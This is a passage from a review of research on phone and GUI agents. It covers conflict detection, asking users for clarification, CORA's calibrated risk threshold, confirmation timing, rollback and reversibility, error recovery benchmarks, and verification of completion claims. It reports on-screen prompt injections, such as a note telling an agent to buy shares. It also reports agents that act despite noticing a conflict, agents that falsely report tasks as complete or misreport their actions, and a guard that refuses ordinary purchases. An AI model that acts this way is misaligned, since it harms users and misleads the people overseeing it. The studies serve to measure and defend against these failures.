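| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7 | 31.5 | 11.5 | 58.5 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 47.0 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5 | 76.2 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 50.6 | 48.4 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 74.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

These scores may make the agents look more reckless than they are. If the user asks for "delete" but clearly wants to save the file, an agent that quietly taps "Save" has done what the user wanted, but it fails the test just like an agent that taps "Delete". The benchmark also reports how often agents carried on instead of stopping, but this measure is based only on the type of action, so it treats both taps the same. Stopping would still be safer when a file is at stake.

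The prompt raised GPT-5 from under 5% to about half, and it did no worse on workable instructions. It could evidently recognise many of the conflicts but didn't check for them unless told to. UI-Venus, a model trained specifically to operate interfaces, barely changed. Some agents mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and acted anyway, much as Gemini did with the odd permission request.

Huang and colleagues also built a stronger remedy, ConflictGuard, which changes the model's internal activity. They first compare this activity on workable and faulty versions of the same instruction to find the pattern that marks a conflict. If the pattern appears during a task, ConflictGuard pushes the model's activity towards ending the task. Together with the prompt, this raised Qwen3-VL-32B's success to 84.2% on contradictory instructions and 71.4% on those that didn't match the screen, while its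 score on workable instructions fell by only one point.

The push has to be applied selectively. When the researchers applied it to every instruction, the score of another model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on workable instructions dropped from 76.8% to 29.2%. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which most companies that rent a model from another developer don't have.

Conflicts that emerge partway through a task are harder to handle. In 50 longer tasks, the agent could discover the problem only after several steps, such as when it opened a page and the requested item wasn't there. Qwen3-VL-8B stopped correctly in 2% of these tasks, compared with 12% with the prompt and 36% with ConflictGuard.

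### Training agents to ask

Ending the task is unnecessary when asking the user a question would be enough. In 2025, two groups with ties to the phone and shopping industries tried to train agents to ask such questions.

For *InquireMobile* (2025), Ai, Bu and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba, collected about 80,000 screenshots as people browsed apps on real phones. Annotators picked out 975 in which an agent would need the user, such as logins, payments, file deletions and confusing pop-ups. The team used these to train a small model with an extra action for calling the user, then tested it on 190 instructions that were likely to require a question. Some were deliberately vague, like "One of my socks is torn", which might be a request to buy new socks.

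The trained model asked a suitable question at the right time in 52.6% of cases, compared with 5.8% for the best of the other models scored on this measure. But it completed only 7.9% of the tasks. It still tapped the wrong places, opened the wrong apps and misread pages, and asking good questions doesn't fix those errors.

An agent can also easily learn to ask too much. After the first stage of training, in which the model imitated examples, it often asked for confirmation when the user wanted it to carry on. A second stage rewarded it for choosing the correct action, which sometimes meant carrying on without asking. On a scale from 0 to 5, about 200 people recruited in places such as stations and shopping malls rated the first-stage version 1.45 and the finished one 2.25. They complained that the early version's repeated requests were redundant and didn't help with the task. The finished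 version's rating was the highest of the models compared, but still poor.

*VeriOS* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study done with the phone maker OPPO, sorts the reasons for asking the user into four kinds: something has gone wrong on the device, the action is sensitive, the user has left out information, or several choices would fit the request. Existing agents, tested on phone, tablet, computer and web screens, identified the situation correctly only 47–61% of the time. About 40% of the screens were normal, so an agent that called every screen normal would not have done much worse.

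After training, the larger version of their agent chose the right action on 73.8% of screens, against 54.0% for the best existing model. It improved most when information was missing, from 21.4% to 73.2%, although judging by the percentages, only about 14 test screens seem to have lacked information. The existing models' low scores on these screens are unsurprising, because an agent that doesn't ask can only guess what the user left out. When several choices would fit, the trained agent was right only 47.6% of the time. On normal screens it did about as well as the best existing model.

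Wu and colleagues also allow the agent only one question per step, and it must act once the user answers. This prevents an endless exchange, but an agent that misunderstands the answer can't check again before it taps.

### CORA's calibrated threshold

These agents learn from examples when to ask, and nobody can choose in advance how many harmful actions they may let through. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, published in April, try to provide such a setting. Their system works around an existing agent and checks each action before the phone executes it:

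1. The agent proposes an action, such as a tap on "Send".
2. A model called the Guardian gives the action a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the user's request, the screen, the recent history and the action itself.
3. If the score is at or below a threshold, the phone executes the action.
4. If the score is higher, a second model, the Diagnostician, explains the risk and chooses whether to end the task, ask the user or make the agent reconsider.

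CORA scores the action as well as the screen, which matters because a payment page may have "Cancel" right beside "Confirm transfer". To defend against prompt injection, it also keeps the user's original request fixed and treats all on-screen text as evidence rather than instructions. In one comparison at the same threshold, this defence reduced harmful executed actions from 5.58% to 1.30% of steps.

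The threshold comes from conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses a separate set of labelled cases, the calibration data. For each case $Z$, let $\ell(Z)$ be 1 if the proposed action is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let $s$ be the Guardian's score. The loss at threshold $\tau$ is

$$L(Z;\tau) = \ell(Z)\cdot \mathbb{1}\{s \le \tau\}.$$

The loss is therefore 1 only when an action is harmful and the system would execute it. With $n$ calibration cases and a target rate $\alpha$, CORA sets its threshold $\hat{\tau}$ to the highest value of $\tau$ between 0 and 1 that satisfies the condition

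$$\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(Z_i;\tau)}{n+1}\le \alpha.$$

The extra 1 stands for the next, unseen action and assumes the worst about it. If the next case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning roughly that it comes from the same mixture of situations, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(Z_{n+1};\hat{\tau})\right]\le \alpha.$$

With 199 calibration cases and a 5% target, the condition is $(k+1)/200 \le 0.05$, where $k$ is the number of harmful actions that the system would execute in the calibration data. This allows at most nine, so CORA raises the threshold as far as it can without letting a tenth through. A 1% target would allow only one harmful action. For a 0.1% target, the developer would need at least 999 cases, because with $n$ cases the left side of the condition is $1/(n+1)$ even if the system executes no harmful actions.

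The bound limits harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions, so the share of executed actions that are harmful can be higher. If an agent proposes 100 actions and the system executes 50, including five harmful ones, the bounded rate is 5%, although 10% of the executed actions were harmful. The bound also treats all harms alike, so a wrongly shared photo counts the same as an emptied bank account.

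A 5% target is also loose for everyday use. It would permit up to about two harmful actions in every three 13-step tasks. An agent meets the target without any guard if fewer than 5% of the actions it proposes are harmful.

### What CORA achieved on Phone-Harm

Feng and colleagues tested CORA on their own benchmark, Phone-Harm, which has 150 harmful tasks in 29 apps and 150 harmless ones. The harmful tasks are split equally among harmful requests from the user, prompt injections on the screen, and harmless requests that the agent could carry out in a harmful way. Another AI model judged whether each action was harmful.

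The table shows the share of steps that were both harmful and executed, and a score for choosing the right intervention on harmful steps. CORA's underlying agent was AutoGLM, a phone agent from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| System | Harmful and executed, harmful tasks | Harmful and executed, all 300 tasks | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM alone | 3.58% | 1.79% | 39.6 |
| AutoGLM with CORA | 4.37% | 2.19% | 85.3 |
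| UI-TARS-1.5 | 5.73% | 2.87% | 57.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.40% | 0.20% | 4.3 |

In this test, CORA did not lower AutoGLM's rate of harmful actions, which was already below 5% without it. CORA's clearest gain was in choosing interventions, but the comparison favours it because Feng and colleagues had trained the Diagnostician to produce the responses scored as correct: ending the task for a harmful request, asking the user about an injection, and reconsidering after an agent's mistake.

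The CORA paper also reports that CORA raised the "goal achievement rate" from 44.4% to 79.8%. The appendix defines this rate as the share of steps executed, not the share of tasks completed. By that definition, an agent with no guard should score 100%, so the comparison is hard to interpret. In a small test on 20 AndroidWorld tasks, which is easier to interpret, AutoGLM completed six tasks alone and eight with CORA.

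CORA rarely interrupted harmless tasks, sending only 0.42% of their steps to the Diagnostician. For tasks of 13 steps, that is about one interruption every 18 tasks. CORA did much worse on MobileRisk, another group's benchmark, where it caught 76.5% of the harmful cases but also flagged 53.9% of the safe ones.

### Why a new app weakens the guarantee

The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration data. Suppose most dangerous actions in that data are taps on buttons labelled "Pay", "Send" or "Delete". A new shopping app might place an order when the user swipes a picture of a parcel. If the Guardian gives this swipe a low score, the phone executes it, and the nine-in-199 calculation gives no estimate of how often this will happen. An update that redesigns a familiar app could cause the same problem.

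CORA can partly correct for such differences by giving more weight to calibration cases from apps that the user opens often. This helps if the calibration data contains a few cases from a popular app, but not if it contains none, because there is nothing to weight. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that weighting doesn't necessarily restore the original guarantee.

Phone-Harm is not part of the calibration data, since people wrote its tasks separately. CORA's result of 4.37% on the harmful tasks is below 5%, but it therefore doesn't show that the bound held. The researchers also tested CORA with a 5% target on 1,075 cases held out from training. Harmful executed actions made up 2.42% of steps in one comparison but 5.67% in another that focused on the Diagnostician. The bound applies to the Guardian's threshold, so the second rate may have been higher because the Diagnostician let through some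 actions that the Guardian had blocked.

### When checking saves time

An agent can reduce mistakes by asking before every tap, but then the user might as well do the task by hand. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of confirmations as a problem of saving the user time.

Researchers watched eight people use three commercial agents for tasks such as planning a trip and filling a shopping cart. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. When something was wrong, participants usually looked through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

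The model adds up the time for all of this. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step $i$ and will next check after step $j$. The expected time to finish the task is

$$T[i,j] = c_j + P_{ij}V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} q_m\left(\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} d_k + f_m + \sum_{k=m}^{j} r_k + V_{m-1}\right).$$

$c_j$ is the time for the check, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that all the steps since the last check are correct. $V_j$ is the expected remaining time from step $j$ if later checks come at the best moments. The sum covers the cases in which something went wrong. In it, $q_m$ is the probability that the first error was at step $m$, $d_k$ is the time to inspect step $k$, $f_m$ is the time to explain the correction, and $r_k$ is the time to redo step $k$. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the best steps at which to check.

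In the study's shopping task, the agent takes eight steps of about 20 seconds each and has an 87.5% chance of getting each one right, so the chance of getting all eight right is only 34%. If it makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo steps 2 to 8, for a total of 15 steps and 300 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, the agent redoes only steps 2 to 4 before continuing, for a total of 11 steps and 220 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 7, the check after step 4 takes time without catching it.

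Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's schedule of checks and a single check at the end. The schedule reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. The benefit depended on where the error was. The schedule reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

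Each check was also 38% quicker on average, because people had to remember only the last few steps. Most participants (77%) disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their work.

This model accounts only for time, so it might skip a check before a payment if the agent is usually reliable. Redoing a step doesn't bring back money or a message that the agent has already sent. The researchers therefore suggest that future systems add mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Gemini usually stops before a purchase, which is a check of this kind.

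### Getting used to the question

Habituation is the tendency to pay less attention to something the more often it appears. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* cites earlier studies in which phone users routinely granted apps too much access, partly because of habituation. Agents could make the problem worse, since they may ask the user several questions during a single errand. Someone who has approved 30 correct orders will probably not read the 31st carefully and could miss a wrong address.

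False alarms make this more likely. If one case in 100 were harmful and CORA performed as it did on MobileRisk, it would raise about 70 false alarms for every harmful case it caught. Not all of these would reach the user, because the Diagnostician can also make the agent reconsider, but a user who got even a tenth of them would soon get into the habit of tapping "Yes".

The study by Zhou and colleagues can't show how quickly this happens. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert. In everyday use, most checks will find nothing wrong. One participant compared the agent to a new employee whose work needs fewer checks once they have proved reliable. The model can account for this by raising its estimate of the agent's accuracy, but the user doing the remaining checks will have come to expect success.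 The researchers suggest keeping occasional checks even for accurate agents to keep users attentive.

If an app asks for an optional permission, the agent can usually deny it without asking the user, who can still grant it later. The agent could ask only about permissions the task depends on and actions that are hard to reverse.

When the agent does ask, the app's own screen is again a safer guide than the agent's summary. In the early study with eight people, the most common error was a mismatch between the agent's reported and actual actions. For instance, an agent doing a travel task listed July 4 as the date it had chosen, but the screenshot showed July 9.

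None of these studies followed people for long enough to measure habituation. A better test would have people use the same agent for a month, occasionally insert a wrong address or price into an order, and check whether they still noticed these errors in the fourth week.

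## Detecting and undoing the agent's mistakes

When an agent orders lamb curry for a vegetarian, fixing the mistake involves three separate problems. The agent or the user has to notice the wrong dish. The agent then has to return the app to a point where it can order correctly. If the order has already gone through, someone also has to get the restaurant to cancel it, because going back to the menu doesn't cancel the order.

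Few developers have worked on reversing what an agent has done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had a way to reverse outside effects such as payments.

### Why a phone has no general undo

A text editor can undo a deletion because it keeps a list of its own changes. An agent's task leaves changes in the agent's own history, in the app, in the phone's storage and on other companies' servers, and no single program controls them all.

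*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a developer can always cut the agent's history back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse what the agent has changed in the world. Cutting the history without reversing the changes is risky because an agent that no longer has a record of placing an order may place it again.

Even returning to the previous screen can go wrong. Android's Back button moves between screens without reversing what happened on them. *MobileExplorer* (2026), which lets an agent try out parts of an app before it commits to a route, reports that Back may skip several pages and that a tap can bring up a new permission prompt. Its agent compares screenshots to check where it is and, if necessary, restores the earlier screen by replaying its actions. Replaying is fine for actions such as opening a menu, but repeating a tap on "Place order" could place a second order.

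In an emulator, researchers can save the whole state of the phone and restore it later. *PrecogUI* (2026) does this only in emulators that support it, and otherwise goes back through the app's own buttons or restarts the test task. On a user's phone, restoring an old state would also remove messages that had arrived since, and it would not cancel an order the agent had already placed with a restaurant.

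Undoing an action also requires preparation. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for several agents working on shared data, each tool saves whatever a reversal will need before it acts. For example, a tool that deletes a database copies the contents first. A phone agent would similarly have to note the old delivery address before typing a new one. CoAgent offers no way to reverse external emails or payments.

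### From a draft to a payment

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone recorded that state in full, the agent can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Unsaved drafts can meet all three. A sent message fails the third, and a payment usually fails the second as well, because a refund needs the recipient or the bank to act.

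| Action | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a draft | Put back the old text, if the app or agent kept it | Usually nothing |
| Adding an item to a cart | Remove it | Usually nothing |
| Sending a message | Retract it, if the app allows this, or send a correction | The recipient may have read it |
| Placing an order | Cancel it before the seller has gone too far | A confirmation email, perhaps a fee |
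| Making a payment | Ask for a refund | A delay, or the whole loss if the recipient refuses |

Whether an action can be undone depends on its timing and stage as much as on its type. In *From Interaction to Impact*, a 2024 study from Apple and the University of Washington, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues held workshops with 12 experts on the effects of actions in phone apps. The researchers had started with a scale from instantly reversible to irreversible, but the experts found it too crude. Some messaging apps, for instance, let people retract a message for only about two minutes, and an order is easier to cancel before it ships.

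Experts can also disagree about how reversible the same action is. Waghmare and Sufi put intended messages to outsiders in their least reversible class, even if the sender can delete them. Yang and colleagues consider a mistaken notification an error the agent can compensate for with a second message. A correction is usually good enough for a wrong meeting time, but it does little when a medical result has been sent to the wrong friend.

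Sufi reviewed 148 tools with help from an AI model, and the resulting reversibility ratings matched the project's draft labels for only 75. An agent that asks for confirmation only before "irreversible" actions therefore depends on labels that careful reviewers may dispute.

Restoring an earlier state can do damage. In tests with files, Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy after someone else had edited the file, which erased that person's work. Merging the two versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. An agent that restores yesterday's version of a shared shopping list could likewise delete the milk a partner has since added.

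### How much does catching errors help?

Suppose each step of a task goes wrong with probability $e$, and the agent catches and repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they matter. If the steps are independent, a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability

$$P = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 20-step task 67% of the time ($0.98^{20}$). If it catches and repairs half of its errors, each step is effectively 99% reliable and the task succeeds 82% of the time, the same improvement as from a model that makes half as many errors. Repairing four errors in five would raise the success rate to 92%.

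Real steps aren't independent, though. If the agent misreads "vegetable curry" at the start, it can find the lamb, add it to the basket and check out without a single wrong tap. Checking each tap won't catch the mistake, and a checker that runs on the same model as the agent may misread the same words.

Asking the agent again often doesn't help. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* that agents tended to be overconfident and that weaker ones often proposed the same action several times when asked for alternatives. In the tests reported in *Coati*, the agent completed an average of 86.5% of tasks over three trials. It completed 82% of tasks in all three, compared with the roughly 65% expected if the trials had been independent. It evidently kept failing on many of the same tasks, so a second attempt would correct fewer failures than it would if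 trials were independent.

The 67% figure can also be too low if errors cluster. If 2% of all steps are wrong but most of the errors fall in a few difficult runs, more than 67% of runs will contain no error.

The formula also counts all errors equally. An agent that corrects 19 wrong menu selections but misses one wrong payment has caught 95% of its errors, even though the payment matters more to the user.

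### Starting from the first error

Most tests start an agent on a fresh phone and count how often it completes the task, so the score combines its ability to avoid errors with its ability to recover from them. AndroidFlux, the October 2026 benchmark by Lim and colleagues, separates the two. Six models attempted 112 AndroidWorld tasks, and people reviewed the recordings to find the first step where each run went wrong. The researchers chose 80 recordings, one per task, leaving out runs whose only error came at the first or last step.

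For 65 of the tasks, the researchers recreated the situation by replaying the recorded actions up to and including the error. For the other 15, replay didn't lead to the same screen, so they rebuilt the state and saved it in an emulator. The agent under test then took over with a history that presented the earlier steps as its own, and nothing indicated that one of them was wrong. It succeeded only if it repaired the damage and finished the task within the remaining steps.

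The table compares this with the same agents' results on the same 80 tasks from a clean start. The last two columns cover only the 65 replayed cases and show what happened when the agent took over just before or just after the error.

| Agent | Clean start (of 80) | After the error (of 80) | One step before the error (of 65) | After the error (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | 63 | 54 | 41 | 42 |
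| FinalRun | 53 | 35 | 25 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41 | 43 | 34 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 32 | 22 | 19 | 16 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 43 | 21 | 23 | 14 |

Lim and colleagues report 33 successes for FinalRun after the error, but their success rate of 43.75% corresponds to 35. The 33 is probably a misprint, because the 26 successes they report in the replayed cases and the 9 in the others also add up to 35.

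MobileRun and FinalRun did no worse when they started just after the error than just before it. Their drop from a clean start therefore seems to come mostly from having to continue another model's unfinished run. This finding is useful for systems that pass a stuck task to a stronger model, but less useful for judging how an agent handles its own mistakes. GUI-Owl-32B completed nine fewer tasks when it started after the error than before it. Gemini 3.8 Flash's gain of two tasks means little, because the number of recoveries varied by up to seven when the test was repeated with the same model.

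The software around the model made a large difference. Gemini 3.0 Flash recovered in 22 cases with a plain prompt and in 54 inside MobileRun, an improvement Lim and colleagues credit to MobileRun's repeated reassessment and replanning. More written reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's recovery rate from 30% to 17.5% but raised GPT-5.6 Terra's from 27.5% to 45%, perhaps because GPT-5.6 Terra's training included reasoning about app screens.

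Agents recovered more easily from a badly executed step, such as a missed tap, than from going to the wrong part of the app. After a missed tap, the plan is still right and the agent can try again, whereas an agent that has opened the wrong menu must first recognise the mistake.

The best remedy depended on when the error happened. In a larger set of 312 cases, going back to just before an error raised success by about 9 percentage points if the error came in the first three steps, but by only 3 points if it came after seven or more steps. For late errors, giving the agent one good next action helped more, raising success by about 6 points compared with giving it a bad one. A phone assistant stuck near the end of a long task might therefore do better to ask the user for one tap than to start again.

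### Can a model pick the right repair?

Usually, nobody will be there to supply the good action, so Lim and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise it. A reward model scores possible actions, and developers can use the scores to train an agent or choose its next step. The test has 100 situations, most of them just after an error, each with two possible actions. To decide which action was better, the researchers let 12 agents continue from each action and counted how many finished the task.

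Reward models trained on an existing dataset, UI-Genie, ranked about 90% of that dataset's own pairs correctly. On the recovery pairs, the two best scored 49% and 52%, no better than chance. UI-Genie's wrong examples were made by deliberately corrupting correct runs, so they probably don't resemble the mistakes agents make on their own. Agents trained to use phones did slightly better when the researchers ranked each pair by which action the agent was more likely to choose. The best agent ranked 60 pairs correctly. At least one of five agents was right on 82 pairs, but in actual phone use there is no way to tell which agent is right.

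Training on real errors seems more promising. Lim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on a mixture of ordinary examples and situations around a first error. Its success rate rose from 20.0% to 27.7% when it started clean, and from 21.5% to 26.2% when it started after an error. Training it only on error situations raised its success rate after an error further, to 30.8%, but lowered its clean-start rate to 18.5%.

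### Checking the phone instead of the agent's word

An agent can't recover from an error it hasn't noticed, and once it wrongly reports that a task is complete, it stops looking for errors. Coati, an Android agent from November 2026, tries to prevent this by checking the model's claims against evidence that Coati's own software records on the phone.

Coati compares the screen before and after each action, looking for changes where it tapped, such as a switch that moved or a counter that went up. When the model marks the task as done, a second check compares the request with the current screen, the last result screen from every other app involved, and a record of any repeated actions. If the check finds that the task isn't done, the agent receives the reason and continues working. If the check is unavailable, for example because it timed out, Coati reports the task as "unverified" instead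 of complete.

The record of repeated actions matters when the result doesn't fit on one screen. In one test, the agent had to hide six sold listings in a marketplace app. It hid one and said it was finished, and a check of the final screen missed the other five because they were further down the list. Once Coati kept a record of which items it had handled and whether it had reached the end of the list, it completed this task in all five runs.

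All the agents in the comparison used Gemini 3.8 Flash on the 116 AndroidWorld tasks. A false completion here is a task that the agent reported as complete but that failed AndroidWorld's own check.

| Agent | False completions, as a share of reported completions | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Coati | 5.4% | 172 seconds |
| Coati without its verification system | 8.0% | Not reported |
| Midscene | 7.5% | 179 seconds |
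| FinalRun | 14.5% | 224 seconds |

One in 19 of Coati's reports that it had completed a task was false, compared with one in seven of FinalRun's. The benefit of the verification system is less certain. Without it, nine of 112 such reports were false. At the one-in-19 rate, about six would have been, and a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

The checks also probably rejected some correct work. They rejected about 20 completion claims per trial, while the version without checks made only nine false claims in its one trial. In a separate test, Coati changed all the right items in an app, but the check rejected the result three times because no single screen showed them all.

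Checking must add some time, since a second model call follows each action in this set-up, but how much is unknown without a time for the version with checks switched off. Coati has a faster mode in which the phone software compares the screens and a small model takes the simple steps. This mode cut the median time for seven everyday tasks from 64 to 39 seconds, mostly by avoiding calls to the large model.

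Some errors don't show on any screen. In one task, Coati tapped the end of the brightness slider, which then looked full, but the setting was still short of the maximum. In another, the camera didn't respond to the tap on the shutter, and the check accepted the result because the viewfinder looks the same before and after a photo. Checking the phone's brightness setting and photo folder would have revealed these errors. A delivery order is harder to verify because the decisive record is on the company's server.

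Coati runs a check before actions such as submitting, paying or sending. In one run, the check showed that the agent was about to order two copies instead of three, and the agent corrected the number before submitting. Catching an error at this point is more useful than finding it afterwards, but a failed check doesn't block the tap.

### Telling the user what can still be undone

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, October 2026) describes TaskVM, a system that lets the user supervise the result of a task instead of the agent's individual steps. Suppose the user wants to postpone a project briefing by a day. TaskVM shows the new date as the desired state and lets the user mark a flight booking as something the agent must not change. It shows both next to what the calendar and other apps currently display. A separate model checks new screenshots to see whether the date has changed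 and the booking has stayed the same.

TaskVM also sorts the agent's past actions by whether they can be undone. It can reverse some directly, such as ticking a box in a form the agent hasn't submitted. For others, such as a mistaken announcement, it can only send a correction. It treats a completed payment as irreversible and locks it. Before a rollback, the user sees which steps TaskVM can restore and which effects will remain. Yang and colleagues warn that a saved checkpoint is "not time travel", because TaskVM has to undo steps using the apps' ordinary buttons.

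In an automated test of 36 tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21 and a simpler agent using the same model did so in 18, but TaskVM took 2.2 times as long. TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that called for it. The simpler agent failed to do so in all three of its such trials because it had no rollback function.

Yang and colleagues then had 37 people supervise agents through TaskVM and through an ordinary chat window. The agents' runs were recorded and contained the same errors in both conditions, so the study measures how people used the controls, not whether rollback worked.

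| Measure | TaskVM | Chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control over recovery (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| People who used rollback | 11 | 2 |
| Interventions that were correct by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |

People felt more in control with TaskVM but were no better at correcting the agent. About half succeeded with each interface, but nobody succeeded with both. This would be very unlikely if the results depended mainly on people's skill, so which tasks they received probably had a large influence.

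Feeling more in control could be harmful if it made people careless. The study gives little sign of this, though the evidence is limited. When asked about the state of the apps, participants were about 70% confident with either interface, and answered every question correctly in 12 of 21 cases with TaskVM and 9 of 20 with chat.

### Predicting the outcome before the tap

If an action can't be reversed, checking it is only useful before the agent takes it. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, July 2026) presents a system that predicts what an action will do and stops the agent if the result looks dangerous. The system first screens the user's request for obvious harm. Then, before each action, an 8-billion-parameter model uses the screenshot and the proposed tap to predict the next screen in words, and labels the action safe or unsafe.

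In one example, the user asks the agent to look at a note that contains a prompt injection telling it to buy 100 Nvidia shares. The original Qwen model, used as a guard, classified opening the trading app as safe. SeerGuard predicted an unauthorised purchase and stopped the agent. CORA also scores actions in advance, but SeerGuard describes the predicted outcome, so a user could read why it intervened.

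Yu and colleagues tested SeerGuard with three models on 150 risky and 100 harmless tasks. The following rates are calculated from the combined scores they report.

| Model | Risky tasks completed, alone | With SeerGuard | Harmless tasks completed, alone | With SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 13% | 92% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 16% | 93% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% | 13% | 42% | 34% |

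SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the risky completions, but with the two stronger models it also prevented about a quarter of the harmless ones. GPT-5.1 refused 1% of the harmless tasks on its own and 22% with SeerGuard. The training data may partly explain this. In one example, the user asks to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon, yet the data labels tapping the checkout button "unsafe". A shopping assistant trained this way will tend to refuse the last step of an ordinary purchase.

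The predictions are often wrong. On yes-or-no questions about the next screen, the model was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 83.2% for people and 50% for guessing. CORA also made many errors on MobileRisk, where its scores imply that it caught 81 of 102 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 41 of 102 safe ones.

SeerGuard lets a harmful tap through when it misses a danger, but it can also do harm by ending a task on a false alarm. If it stops an agent after the agent has cancelled an old booking but before it has made the new one, the user is left with no booking. Handing control to the user at that point would be safer than refusing to continue.

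Prediction can also mislead an agent that was about to do the right thing. Xu and colleagues gave agents descriptions or images of the predicted result of each possible action. With descriptions of the expected changes, Gemini 3 Flash's success on AndroidWorld rose from 50.6% to 66.6%, although each task took more than three times as long. But Qwen3-VL-8B, running in a more elaborate framework that already checked its own work, fell from 57.2% to between 51% and 55%, depending on the form of the prediction. Xu and colleagues found that the predictor sometimes predicted the wrong outcome for a correct action, especially when the result depended on an app's particular rules.

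SeerGuard adds about 1.7 seconds per step, which is acceptable for a task running in the background. Restricting it to taps that send, pay, delete or share would save time and avoid many false alarms, but SeerGuard would then miss a dangerous action triggered by an unfamiliar button.

### What the user needs after a failure

A user who discovers that the agent ordered lamb curry by mistake needs a record they can read in a few seconds. "Used the delivery app at 6:42" leaves out the details of the order, and 40 screenshots take too long to look through. A useful entry would give the dish, price, address and order number, the user's original request, and whether the agent or the user tapped "Place order". It should also mark steps that nobody could verify. The agent has to record these details as it acts, since *Always-On Agents* notes that a system can't trace and reverse effects it never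 recorded. The record also has to survive a crash. An early version of Coati lost its saved task state when the phone lost power.

The record shows what the agent did, but the user also needs to know the order's current state. The restaurant may have rejected the order, or a second attempt may have created a duplicate. The agent should therefore reopen the order page instead of relying on its history. Even an up-to-date page may not confirm the whole outcome. Yang and colleagues point out that a booking page can show a new flight date without proving that the airline has processed the refund.

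The user must also be able to stop the agent before its attempts to fix a mistake make things worse. Coati keeps pause and stop buttons on the screen while it works. In TaskVM, if the user pauses the agent and changes the task while the model is still choosing a tap, the system discards that tap when it arrives. It can't take back a tap that has already reached the app.

Stopping the agent doesn't cancel the order, so the record should link to the app's own cancellation page, or give the restaurant's phone number if there isn't one. Any cancellation deadline should be at the top, because a user who has to read through the agent's steps first may not reach the cancel button before the restaurant sends out the curry.
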